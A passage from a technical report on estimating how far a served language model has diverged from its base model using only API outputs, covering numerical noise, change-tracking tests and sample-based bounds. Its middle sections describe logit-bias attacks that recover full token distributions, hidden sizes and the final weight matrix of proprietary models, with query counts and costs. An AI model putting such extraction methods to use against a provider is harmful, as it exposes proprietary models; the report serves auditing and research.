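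To show the effect, Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, which should always give the same answer, and got 80 different ones. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". With software that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test such software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the usual software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the graphics processors could also change a model's responses.

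The size of the noise depends on the number format. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, stores 7 bits after the leading digit, or two to three significant decimal digits. FP16 stores 10 and the 32-bit FP32 stores 23. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of the same weights, one generating text token by token and the other processing the finished text in a single pass. The divergence between the runs was about 0.0011 nats per token in BF16, 0.000018 in FP16 and less than a billionth in FP32. Comparing an API's log-probabilities with a local pass through p introduces the same mismatch.

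This noise does not average out completely, because a token is slightly more likely to be generated when the noise has raised its probability. The reported log q is therefore slightly too high on average, and an unmodified base model behind an API would seem to have moved. At 0.0011 nats per token, the apparent movement is 0.55 nats over 500 tokens, which is between the bounds for best-of-3 and best-of-4 sampling. It is about 7 nats over the 6,500-token responses of a reasoning model, which is more than the film-review model's total divergence. The bias hardly matters for a short response from a heavily tuned model.

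*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) generated responses with one piece of software and scored them with another, using the same weights. In BF16, the gap between the two log-probabilities of a response grew with its length. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch about 24 times smaller. An outsider can't choose the provider's number format but can measure the noise by running the same procedure on an open model that the provider is supposed to serve unchanged. The measured distance should be near zero, and whatever remains is an estimate of the noise floor.

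### Rounding, and what it reveals

Reported values are also rounded, which leaves a pattern in the differences between them. At the start of the forum poem, the top tokens had log-probabilities of −0.434747, −1.434747, −2.934747 and −3.934747. The differences between these are all multiples of 0.125, as are nearly all the other differences in the thread. One user there took this as a sign that OpenAI was tampering with the values.

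The number format explains it better. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers, which doubles each time their size doubles. Logits between 16 and 32 can only take values 0.125 apart. The softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit, which gives all the log-probabilities the same trailing digits but does not change the differences between them.

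*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to test which number format a model uses internally. BF16 can represent only 65,536 values, so if the logits are in BF16, the first token's logit must be one of them. Each possible logit implies a value for the subtracted constant. The test adds that constant back to the other 19 log-probabilities and rejects the constant unless every result is also a BF16 number, allowing for small rounding errors. If some constant passes, the logits were probably in BF16. The test tries coarser 8-bit formats before BF16 and defaults to FP32 if nothing fits.

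With 100 prompts per model, the test indicated FP32 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and BF16 for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. For every model, at least 97% of the prompts gave the same result. The longer write-up, *precision extraction*, notes that the test detects only the format of the logits just before the softmax, and that a provider could defeat it by adding random noise to the log-probabilities. The test also mistook one 8-bit format for another in 11% of trials on a model with known precision.

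The test helps measure divergence mainly because it lets an outsider run p with logits in the same format as q. Rounding logits to steps of 0.125 creates a divergence of roughly 0.0007 nats at a position where many tokens share the probability, and less where one token dominates. The reported log-probabilities are correct if the server also samples from the rounded logits, because the rounding is then part of q, but they are slightly wrong if it samples from more precise ones.

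An API user's own arithmetic can add further error. When two distributions are close, their divergence is a very small sum of much larger positive and negative terms, and the error from rounding those terms can be larger than the divergence itself. Yang and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with two compressed copies that behaved almost identically. PyTorch's standard function, working in FP16, underestimated the average divergence by 19% for one copy and 4% for the other, and gave negative values at 30% and 12% of tokens. The usual advice is to set negative values to zero, but this doesn't correct the positive values that are also wrong. Yang and colleagues recommend computing from logits instead of rounded probabilities. An API user usually can't get the logits, but can leave the log-probabilities as they are and do the arithmetic in high precision.

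### Tracking changes with a single token

Noise of this kind makes it impossible to detect a changed model simply by checking whether its log-probabilities are identical to last week's. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* treats each reported value as a random draw and tests whether the averages have moved. The prompt is the single letter "x", and the API generates one token and returns its top-k list. The test then works as follows:

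1. Send the prompt ten times to the earlier version of the endpoint and ten times to the later one.
2. Average each token's log-probability over the ten lists from each version. If a token is missing from a list, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
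4. Shuffle the 20 lists into two random groups of ten, many times over, and recompute the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one.

To measure sensitivity, the paper introduced a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others have some weights deleted or random noise added to their weights. The paper applied TinyChange to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and mixed the test prompts with random user traffic to reproduce the noise from batching.

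Log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.915. The AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. Two text-only methods had lower AUCs: 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, which compares 50-token responses to 25 prompts, and 0.878 for a test based on accuracy on 100 algebra questions. Tracking's lead over the algebra test is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 for tracking, 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra test). Hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 with tracking, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra questions.

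The paper also followed 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models. The alarm was much less sensitive than in the laboratory because it required a statistic above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, but no provider confirmed a change. Two companies did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and two declined to give details. The results suggest that a hosted open model may not stay the same for long enough to serve as the unchanged control for measuring noise.

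### Why a detected change is not a divergence

The tracking method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but that doesn't mean it can measure a very small divergence. Its statistic weights every listed token equally, while KL(q‖p) weights each token by its probability under q. Comparing q with p in the four-token example gives a statistic of 1.02 and a divergence of 0.203 nats. In a second example, one token has a probability of 0.997 and three others have 0.001 each, and an update cuts each of the three to 0.0003. The statistic is 0.90, nearly as large as before, but the divergence is 0.001 nats, about 200 times smaller.

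The amount of change in one fine-tuning step also varies with the training method and the number format. In the TinyChange experiments, one step of ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times as much as one step of LoRA, a method that adjusts far fewer parameters. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* reports that a single training step raised a model's score on 64 logic puzzles from 0.17 to 0.84 when the weights were in FP32. When the weights were rounded to BF16, they hardly changed, and the score was still 0.19 after three steps.

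A test can be too sensitive to measure how far a model has moved. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used no log-probabilities and instead looked for prompts on which the two most likely tokens were almost tied. At temperature zero, a tiny shift in the logits can then change which token the model outputs. On an extended version of TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. But a slight change to the model and a complete replacement can alter the output in the same way, so the result gives little indication of the size of the change.

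Tracking also differs in its reference point, because it compares an endpoint with its own past, while an optimization budget limits a model's distance from its base. A served model could be 100 nats from its base when tracking starts and never trigger an alarm if it does not change. An outsider who has already estimated the divergence by other means can still use tracking to learn when that estimate is out of date.

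## How were full output distributions recovered from restricted APIs?

The upper bounds in the previous section were loose because a top-k list omits most of the vocabulary. In late 2023 and early 2024, three groups of researchers worked out how to recover the probability of every token, given enough requests, by using the logit bias, a setting that providers offered so that customers could block or encourage particular words. Providers have since changed the interfaces that made the cheapest methods possible, so this section is mainly a history. Some of the methods still work wherever an API accepts a logit bias, and knowing their costs helps in deciding when a full distribution is worth recovering.

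The usual target was OpenAI's API as it stood in early 2024. It let users bias the logits of up to 300 tokens per request, and it returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens after the bias was applied.

### Comparing each token with the most likely one

Suppose the API in the four-token example again shows only A (0.80) and B (0.15), and the outsider wants to know the probability of D. Adding a bias of 5 to D's logit multiplies its weight by e⁵, or about 148, before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to one. The API now reports 0.600 for D and 0.323 for A. The rescaling divided both weights by the same number, so the outsider can calculate D's original probability from the ratio of the new values, the known bias and A's original probability.

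To see why, write ℓ for a logit and Z′ for the number the softmax divides by after the outsider adds a bias β to token i. The reported values, marked with a prime, are

log q′_i = ℓ_i + β − log Z′

log q′_top = ℓ_top − log Z′

Subtracting one from the other removes Z′ and leaves ℓ_i − ℓ_top + β. Without any bias, the same subtraction gives log q_i − log q_top = ℓ_i − ℓ_top. Combining the two results gives

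log q_i = log q′_i − β − log q′_top + log q_top

For token D, this is −0.511 − 5 + 1.129 − 0.223 = −4.605, which is the logarithm of 0.01.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) presented this method at almost the same time. The most likely token serves as a reference and takes up one of the k places in the list, so each request reveals k − 1 other tokens. With five places and a vocabulary of 100,000, one full distribution takes 25,000 requests.

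Filling all five places with new tokens should reduce this to 20,000 calls, and both papers derive a formula for it. But a large bias gives the five chosen tokens almost all the probability, and the formula depends on the tiny remainder, which is lost in rounding. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend the slower version, which they call numerically stable.

Recovering a single token's probability takes only one call. In *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, Finlayson notes that a bias of β multiplies a token's odds, q/(1 − q), by exactly e^β. In the example, D's reported odds are 0.600/0.400, or 1.5. Dividing by e^β, here about 148, gives D's original odds of 0.0101, which correspond to a probability of 0.01. This works even if the API reports only the top token's probability, as long as the bias is large enough to make D the top token.

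Finlayson's note also describes how to lengthen the list with few API calls. The outsider applies a large negative bias to the tokens already seen, so the API returns the next most likely ones. In the example, biasing against A and B makes the API report about 0.80 for C and 0.20 for D. A and B together have 0.95 of the original probability, which leaves 0.05 for the other tokens, so C's true probability is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If the API returns 20 tokens per call and allows biases on up to 300, 16 calls would reveal the 320 most likely tokens, which often leaves very little probability unseen.

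Random variation between calls increases the number of calls needed. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API gave slightly different answers to identical requests, and they modeled each answer as a random pick from a few versions of the output. If the top two tokens are left unbiased, the gap between them identifies the version. With four versions, recovering a full distribution then takes about 133,000 calls. The method would be less reliable if the differences came from batching, as the previous section described, because there could be many more than four versions.

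### Working with one log-probability, or with none

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* also asks how much an outsider could learn from a much more restrictive API, one that shows only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. Lowering a token's logit by 1 frees a little probability, which the softmax shares among all the tokens. The top token's log-probability therefore rises slightly, and the size of the rise reveals the probability of the token that the outsider lowered:

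q_i = (1 − e^(log q_top − log q′_top)) / (1 − 1/e)

Lowering D raises A's log-probability from −0.2231 to −0.2168, and the formula returns 0.01. The method works poorly for rare tokens because the rise is proportional to the probability being measured. If a token's probability is one in a billion, the top log-probability rises by less than a billionth, far below the noise of a real API.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, had already shown that an outsider can recover the full distribution without any log-probabilities. At temperature zero, the API returns the token with the highest logit after the bias is added. The outsider raises the bias on D until D replaces A, then finds the switching point by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. In the example, the switch comes at a bias of 4.382, which is log(0.80/0.01). Repeating this for every token gives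 each logit relative to the top one, and the softmax turns those differences into probabilities.

Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering one distribution by binary search takes 800,000 calls, or eight per token, to find each switching point within a range of 100 to a precision of one millionth. The true number should be higher, because eight is the base-10 logarithm of 100 million, but each call only halves the range. The search therefore needs 27 calls per token, or about 2.7 million in total. This is consistent with an experiment in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026), where finding the relative logits for a vocabulary of 512 tokens took about 14,000 token choices, or 27 per token.

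Biasing many tokens at once is more efficient than biasing one at a time. A request that biases 300 tokens could return any of 301, so the reply can carry up to eight bits, instead of the one bit from learning whether a single biased token was returned. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes a method that keeps a lower and an upper limit for each token's logit. The returned token's biased logit must be at least as high as every other token's, so each reply tightens many limits at once. The search works best when the biases give every token a similar chance of being returned.

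The paper tested all these methods by comparing the recovered logits with the true ones:

| Method | What the API returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token, four others per call | Top 5 log-probabilities | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five tokens per call, no reference | Top 5 log-probabilities | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of −1 | Top log-probability | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | Token only | 7.2 | 10.0 |
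| Many tokens at once | Token only | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens at once, balanced biases | Token only | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The reference-token method was the most precise and used the fewest queries. Using all five places for new tokens should have taken 0.2 queries per logit, but it needed repeated requests with different biases and ended up taking three times as many. The best method without log-probabilities needs about 370,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000, or 3.7 per logit. If the logits are independent and spread evenly over the allowed range, any method of this kind needs at least about 3.0 queries per logit for 18 bits of precision, so none could do much better.

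### How earlier outputs make later ones cheaper

Nearly all language models condense their information about the next token into a list of d numbers, called the hidden state. They then compute the logits by multiplying the hidden state by a fixed matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may exceed 100,000 tokens, while d is usually a few thousand, so a few thousand numbers determine all the logits.

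In the simplest case, d is 1. Suppose the matrix assigns 3, 2, 1 and 0 to tokens A, B, C and D, so a hidden state h produces the logits 3h, 2h, h and 0. If an API shows that A's log-probability is 1.5 above B's, then h is 1.5, and A's must be 3.0 above C's and 4.5 above D's. Someone who doesn't know the matrix can learn the same pattern from one earlier full output, because the gaps between tokens' log-probabilities in every later output are a multiple of the gaps in that one.

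With a larger hidden state, the outsider needs d earlier outputs instead of one. In mathematical terms, the logits lie in a d-dimensional linear subspace, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's image. The outsider can use it as follows:

1. Recover full outputs for d different prompts, and subtract from each output its own average log-probability. This removes the constant that the softmax hides.
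2. At a new position, recover the log-probabilities of only about d tokens.
3. Find the combination of stored outputs that matches those values, and use the same combination to fill in the rest.

For a model with 4,096 hidden numbers, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that each new distribution would take 800 calls, down from 25,000. That assumes five new tokens per call, so the stable method would need about 1,024 calls. The set-up requires 4,096 full outputs at 25,000 calls each, or about 102 million calls, which they estimated would cost $512. But one group could do the set-up and publish the result for everyone else.

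The outsider also doesn't need to know d in advance. Once they have stored enough outputs, each new one is a combination of the old ones, so the number of independent outputs stops growing at d. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* used this to measure the hidden size of five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. The older models ada, babbage and babbage-002 had sizes of 1,024, 2,048 and 1,536, and measuring each cost $1 to $2. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five sizes but asked that the GPT-3.5 sizes stay secret.

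The paper also recovered the final matrix itself, up to an unknown mixing of its columns, for ada at a cost of $4 and for babbage at a cost of $12. It estimated that doing this for the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

Finlayson and colleagues separately used nearly 6,000 outputs from a later GPT-3.5 Turbo to estimate that its hidden size was at most 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the estimate.

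### Telling a full fine-tune from a prompt change

The subspace depends only on the model's final matrix. A change to the hidden prompt alters the hidden state and therefore the logits, but the logits stay in the same subspace. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, including the final matrix, and so it moves the subspace too. Finlayson and colleagues interpret the possible observations like this:

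| Logits | Subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the final matrix alone |
| Changed | Changed in a few directions | LoRA update that included the final matrix |
| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tune |

They tested the principle on saved versions of Pythia-70M, a small open model, from different points in its training. An output from one version fitted only that version's subspace, and not those of the versions saved just before and after it. They left a practical test for LoRA updates to future work.

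Like log-probability tracking, this test can't measure how far the output distribution moved. A new hidden prompt might change every answer and leave the subspace unchanged. The subspace would move after a very light full fine-tune, even though the KL divergence would barely increase.

When the base model is open, though, an outsider could avoid the 102 million set-up calls. The outsider can read the base model's subspace directly from its weights, recover one full output from the served model, and check whether that output lies in that subspace. If it does, tuning probably left the final matrix unchanged, and the outsider can use the base model's subspace for the served model.

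### What recovery buys for measuring divergence

Suppose an outsider has the base model's weights and wants to estimate KL(q‖p) from 200 responses of 250 tokens each, which makes 50,000 positions. The costs differ enormously:

| Method | Calls per position | Total calls | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | 25,000 | 1.25 billion | None |
| Known subspace | 800 | 40 million | About 102 million calls |
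| Returned log-probability of each generated token | Less than one | 200 | None |

At the price Finlayson and colleagues assumed, about $5 per million calls, the reference-token method would cost $6,250. The actual cost would be many times higher, because their estimate was for single-token prompts, and each call here would also have to include the prompt and everything the model had written so far.

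Full recovery would let the outsider compute the exact divergence at every position, as the Rao-Blackwellized estimator requires. In the film-review experiment, this helped about as much as doubling the number of responses, so 400 ordinary requests would achieve about as much as 1.25 billion calls spent on full recovery. Other models may benefit more, but the variance would have to fall by a factor of millions for full recovery to require fewer calls than ordinary sampling.

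Recovering the full distribution for any token after the first also requires an API that can continue a supplied prefix, because every call has to return to exactly the same point in the response. The logit bias can't substitute for this, because it applies to every token of a response. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* used a bias to make a model repeat one token, and recovered logits at each repetition. This is an efficient way to learn the subspace, but a divergence estimate needs prefixes that the served model would write.

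Recovering the first token's distribution can still be worthwhile, because the reinforcement-learned models discussed earlier diverged most from their base models within the first two tokens. Doing this for 100 prompts would take 2.5 million calls with the reference-token method, or far fewer if the outsider lengthened the list to a few hundred tokens and bounded the rest.

Recovery can also fill gaps in an ordinary estimate of KL(q‖p). When the API returns −9999 for a generated token outside its list, one call with a bias on that token supplies the missing value. The number of extra calls depends on how much probability the list leaves out. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* that a top-20 list missed 17.6% of the probability on average for a small Qwen model tuned on mathematics. At that rate,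 about 8,800 of the 50,000 tokens would need an extra call. The share may be lower on text the model wrote itself.

Recovery helps most with KL(p‖q), because it can replace scoring access to q. The estimate needs log q only for the token that the base model chose at each position. With Finlayson's one-call formula, scoring 200 base-model responses would therefore take 50,000 calls, again provided the API can continue a prefix.

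OpenAI has since stopped the logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it reports, which blocks the one-call formula. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower method, which finds the smallest bias that makes a token the most likely one and subtracts that bias from the top token's ordinary log-probability. For D, this gives −0.223 − 4.382 = −4.605. At 27 calls per token, scoring the 200 responses would take 1.35 million calls. Using ten calls per token would reduce the total to 500,000 and still locate each bias within about 0.1 nats.

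All these methods recover the probabilities at the stage where the provider adds the bias. If the provider later cuts off unlikely tokens, the recovered distribution will include tokens that the served model never produces, so KL(p‖q) will appear finite when it is actually infinite.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Most later work has used these methods for other purposes, such as finding hidden prompts or identifying models. Nazir and colleagues showed that d + 1 log-probabilities are enough to recover everything a full output reveals about the hidden state. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this is about 4,600 values instead of 100,277. Needing fewer values let them use many positions in each response to infer the hidden prompt. On one test set for Llama 2 Chat, they recovered 51% of prompts exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method.

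In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) use a tighter constraint than the subspace. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the final multiplication, which confines the logits to the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, so a single full output is enough to identify the model that produced it. In their test, the ellipse distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 7B from the checkpoint just before it. Learning the ellipse through an API is much harder than learning the subspace. At September 2025 prices, the samples alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

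*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) extends the low-rank idea from single positions to whole responses. It proves that an algorithm with access to logits can build a close copy of any model whose logits, arranged in a table of contexts and continuations, are approximately low-rank. The copy is close in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two models give to any set of responses. Such a copy can still give an inaccurate KL divergence. If it misses 1% of responses, and q makes those responses e³⁰⁰ times as likely as p does, they alone contribute 3 nats.

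Nie and colleagues examined what remains unknown when the API returns a top-k list and doesn't accept a logit bias. If the log-probabilities are exact, the distributions consistent with the list can differ in total variation by as much as the total probability of the unlisted tokens. Knowing the base model narrows the possibilities only if the outsider assumes a limit on how much tuning raised the unlisted logits. The outsider can check that limit only on the listed tokens, and in the experiments the assumption failed for heavy supervised fine-tuning. The assumption also limits in advance how far the model may have moved, which is the quantity being measured.

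Providers could also add noise to the logits. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* as a way to hide the hidden size. Fresh noise on every call gives weak protection because an outsider can repeat a request and average the results. In their experiments, it began to fail at around 40 repeats. They propose generating the noise from the hidden state with a secret key, so that identical requests get identical noise and averaging doesn't remove it. The model also chooses its tokens from the altered logits, so the noise becomes part of q and adds to its divergence from p. Recovering the logits one by one would still give the right distribution, but the subspace shortcut would fail.

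Chen and Gong's method recovers the constant that the softmax removes, the one quantity that all the earlier methods leave out. It relies on the rounding described in the previous section, which gets coarser as numbers grow. A bias that pushes two logits past a power of two can therefore change how they round, and so change which token is selected. The outsider can work out the original logits exactly from a series of such results. On test servers running three common open-source programs, the method succeeded for all 128 prompts on each program and took about 120 calls per prompt to recover one pair of logits.

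Divergence depends only on probabilities, so the hidden constant doesn't help measure it. But the experiment shows that an outsider can recover precise logits from current serving software using only a logit bias and the chosen token. If a host provides both and also lets users continue a prefix, an outsider could estimate KL(p‖q) without seeing any log-probabilities. The search would have to cover enough of the vocabulary at each position to turn relative logits into probabilities, which could take up to 370,000 calls per position.

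## What can be concluded from sampled text alone?

The recovery methods in the previous section need a logit bias, and many APIs offer neither that nor log-probabilities, which leaves an outsider with only the text of the responses. If the base model is open, this text still gives an upper bound on KL(q‖p), though usually a loose one. If the base model is also behind a text-only API, samples can give only a lower bound on the divergence, so they can't show that it is small.

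### An upper limit when the base model is open

The outsider collects responses from q, runs them through p and averages −log p. This average estimates the cross-entropy, which equals the entropy of q plus KL(q‖p). Entropy is never negative, so the divergence can't be larger than the cross-entropy. In the four-token example, this upper limit is 0.841 nats, while the true divergence is 0.203 nats. The difference is q's entropy, which the outsider can't subtract without knowing its value.

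A text-only API doesn't show how q split its response into tokens, so the outsider has to split the text again before scoring it. The limit still holds if the new split differs from q's. The probability p gives to any one split is at most the probability it gives to the text as a whole, so a wrong split can only raise the limit.

The limit equals the divergence when q has no entropy, as at temperature zero, where both are 0.693 nats in the example. But that result doesn't carry over to the system most users get, which runs at a higher temperature.

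At other temperatures, repeated samples can tighten the limit. Suppose ten draws give eight A's, one B and one C. The average of −log p over these draws is 0.865 nats, and the observed frequencies (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have an entropy of 0.639. Subtracting one from the other gives 0.226 nats, which is the divergence of the observed frequencies from p. A small sample tends to look less varied than the distribution it came from, so its entropy is too low on average and the difference remains an upper limit on average:

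| Draws from q | Average entropy of the observed frequencies | Average limit on KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.233 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.507 | 0.334 |
| 100 | 0.622 | 0.219 |
| Unlimited | 0.638 | 0.203 |

A single run can still fall below the true value. Ten draws with six A's, three B's and one D give 0.179 nats.

### Why long responses leave the limit loose

The outsider needs repeated responses to estimate entropy from response frequencies, but two long responses are almost never identical. If all N sampled responses differ, the entropy of the observed frequencies is ln N, whatever the true entropy of q. For a million responses, that is 13.8 nats.

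A better calculation wouldn't help much. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) studied lower bounds on entropy that are computed from how often samples repeat and hold with high confidence for every possible distribution. They proved that with N samples, such a bound is almost never above about 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 33 nats for a million samples.

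The entropy of long text is much larger. Kishino and colleagues put the entropy of their test passages at roughly 0.71 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, that is about 2 nats per token, or 490 nats over 250 tokens. A tuned model's answers to one prompt are probably far less varied. If their entropy is only a tenth as large, 49 nats, and the divergence is 6.76 nats, as in the film-review experiment, the cross-entropy is 56 nats. The best guaranteed correction from a million responses would then lower the limit only to about 23 nats.

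The cross-entropy is itself an average over a sample, which adds error. McAllester and Stratos give a margin that holds for any distribution, as long as −log p never exceeds some maximum F. With probability 1 − δ, the sample average is within

F × √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the true cross-entropy. If p gives every token a probability of at least e^−30, then F is 7,500 nats for a 250-token response. With 1,000 responses and 95% confidence, the margin is 322 nats. In practice the spread between responses is much smaller than the worst case. If −log p has a standard deviation of 20 nats, the standard error with 1,000 responses is 0.6 nats. An outsider will normally rely on this smaller figure, but it assumes that the sample hasn't missed rare responses to which p gives almost no probability.

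If the cross-entropy is clearly below an optimization budget, the served model has therefore stayed within that budget on the tested prompts. A cross-entropy this low is most likely when answers are short or the model nearly always answers the same way. If the cross-entropy is above the budget, the outsider cannot tell from it whether the model has stayed within the budget.

### No upper limit when both models return only text

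Without access to p's probabilities, even this limit disappears. The divergence depends on how unlikely q's outputs are under p, and samples from p give little information about outputs that p almost never produces. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that an event with a probability far below 1/n almost never appears in n samples, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from 10^−20.

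Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, use a coin to show how much the divergence can depend on outcomes that are very rare under the base model. Suppose the model being measured is a fair coin, and there are two possible base models, one that gives heads once in two million flips and one that gives heads with probability e^−1,000,000. The chance that 100,000 flips will all be tails is about 95% for the first and practically 100% for the second. Yet the fair coin's divergence is 6.6 nats from the first and about 500,000 nats from the second. Bu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed numbers of samples from the two distributions, every estimator has an unbounded worst-case error. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) reaches the same result.

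An outsider can get around this by assuming that the likelihood ratio q/p never exceeds some number f. Both papers show that the required number of samples from p then grows in proportion to kf/ln k, where k is the number of possible outputs. For a single token with a vocabulary of 100,000 and f = 100, that is about 870,000 samples, up to a constant factor. For a response of just ten tokens, k is 10^50, which would require far too many samples to collect. Assuming a ratio of at most 100 also limits the divergence to ln 100, or 4.6 nats, before the outsider draws any samples.

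### The ln N ceiling on lower limits

A lower bound is possible without such assumptions, but it can't be large. McAllester and Stratos consider an outsider who knows q perfectly and has N samples from p. If the outsider's method for computing a lower bound on KL(q‖p) must be right with high confidence for every pair of distributions, the bound will almost never exceed ln N.

Their proof compares the base model with a slightly altered one:

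1. Build a second base model that behaves like p, except that with probability 1/N it draws its response from q instead.
2. This model gives every output at least 1/N of the probability that q gives it. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most N, and the divergence of q from it is at most ln N.
3. In N samples, there is at least a one-in-four chance that none came from q. The sample then looks exactly like one from p.
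4. A method that often reported more than ln N for p would therefore also do so too often for the second model, where the report would be false.

With a million samples from the base model, an outsider can thus certify at most 13.8 nats, and each additional nat requires 2.7 times as many samples. Certifying the film-review model's 6.76 nats would take at least 860 samples, and certifying 100 nats would take about 10^43. More samples from q don't help, because the ceiling holds even for an outsider who knows q completely. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the ceiling for an outsider who has only samples from both models.

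The outsider can come close to the ceiling with a simple method, which is to pick a feature of the responses and count how often it appears in each model's responses. The divergence between the two frequencies is a lower limit on the divergence between the full response distributions, as with the floors calculated earlier for Olmo and Qwen. If every response from q has the feature and none of N responses from p does, the outsider can be 95% confident that the feature's probability under p is below 3/N. The divergence is then at least about ln(N/3), or 12.7 nats for a million samples.

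Most features separate the models less cleanly. The "Okay" opening gives a lower bound of only 0.68 nats on the trained Olmo model's divergence, and counting it in 1,000 responses from each model would certify about 0.53 nats after allowing for sampling error. The outsider has to choose the feature before counting, or choose it on one set of responses and count on another. Otherwise, a search through many features will find differences that are only chance. A classifier trained to tell the two models' text apart can supply the feature or estimate the likelihood ratio directly, but any guaranteed bound from it has the same ceiling.

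The ceiling applies only to guarantees, so an estimate without a guarantee can far exceed it and still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose fitting probability models to the samples and taking differences between their cross-entropies. They tested this on pairs of correlated normal variables, measuring mutual information, which is itself a KL divergence. They gave each estimator 3,000 batches of 128 samples. When the true value was 106.3 nats, their method gave 104.2, while an established lower-bound method stayed at 4.85, which is ln 128.

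An outsider could do something similar by training one language model on q's responses and another on p's, then comparing their log-probabilities on new responses from q. This is much harder for text than for normal variables, where the fitted models had nearly the right form. Errors in the model trained on q's responses make the estimate too low, while errors in the one trained on p's can push it either way, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

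### Resampling one token at a time

Estimation is easier if the API can continue a supplied prefix. The outsider takes a response from q, cuts it off at some position, and has the base model generate the next token many times. Each sample then has perhaps 100,000 possible outcomes, only a few of them likely, instead of the astronomical number possible for a full response. The ln N ceiling also applies to each position separately, so the total over a long response can far exceed the logarithm of the number of samples.

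Several methods for identifying models or their training data use this kind of resampling. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proposes it for APIs that don't return log-probabilities, using the observed frequencies to estimate the probability of each token in a text and the entropy at each position. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) applies it to OLMo-7B, drawing up to 16 samples after each 16-token prefix. This was enough because the test needed only the rough order of the probabilities.

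Measuring divergence requires token probabilities, which an outsider with only sampled text must estimate from repeated draws. Estimating a token's probability to within 10% takes about 100 draws if the probability is 0.5, 1,900 if it is 0.05 and 100,000 if it is 0.001. With 16 draws, a token with a probability of 0.05 fails to appear 44% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, and the logarithm of that estimate is minus infinity.

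*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) avoids the infinity by adding a small constant to every estimate, and smooths the estimates to make them more stable. This may be adequate for its task of telling whether a text was in a model's training data, but in a divergence estimate the constant would largely determine the answer. A token that never appears contributes 13.8 nats if the constant is one in a million and 27.6 if it is one in a trillion.

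There is a way to avoid choosing a constant, which statisticians call inverse binomial sampling. The outsider keeps drawing until the base model produces the token that q wrote. If this happens on draw K, the estimate of −log p is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)

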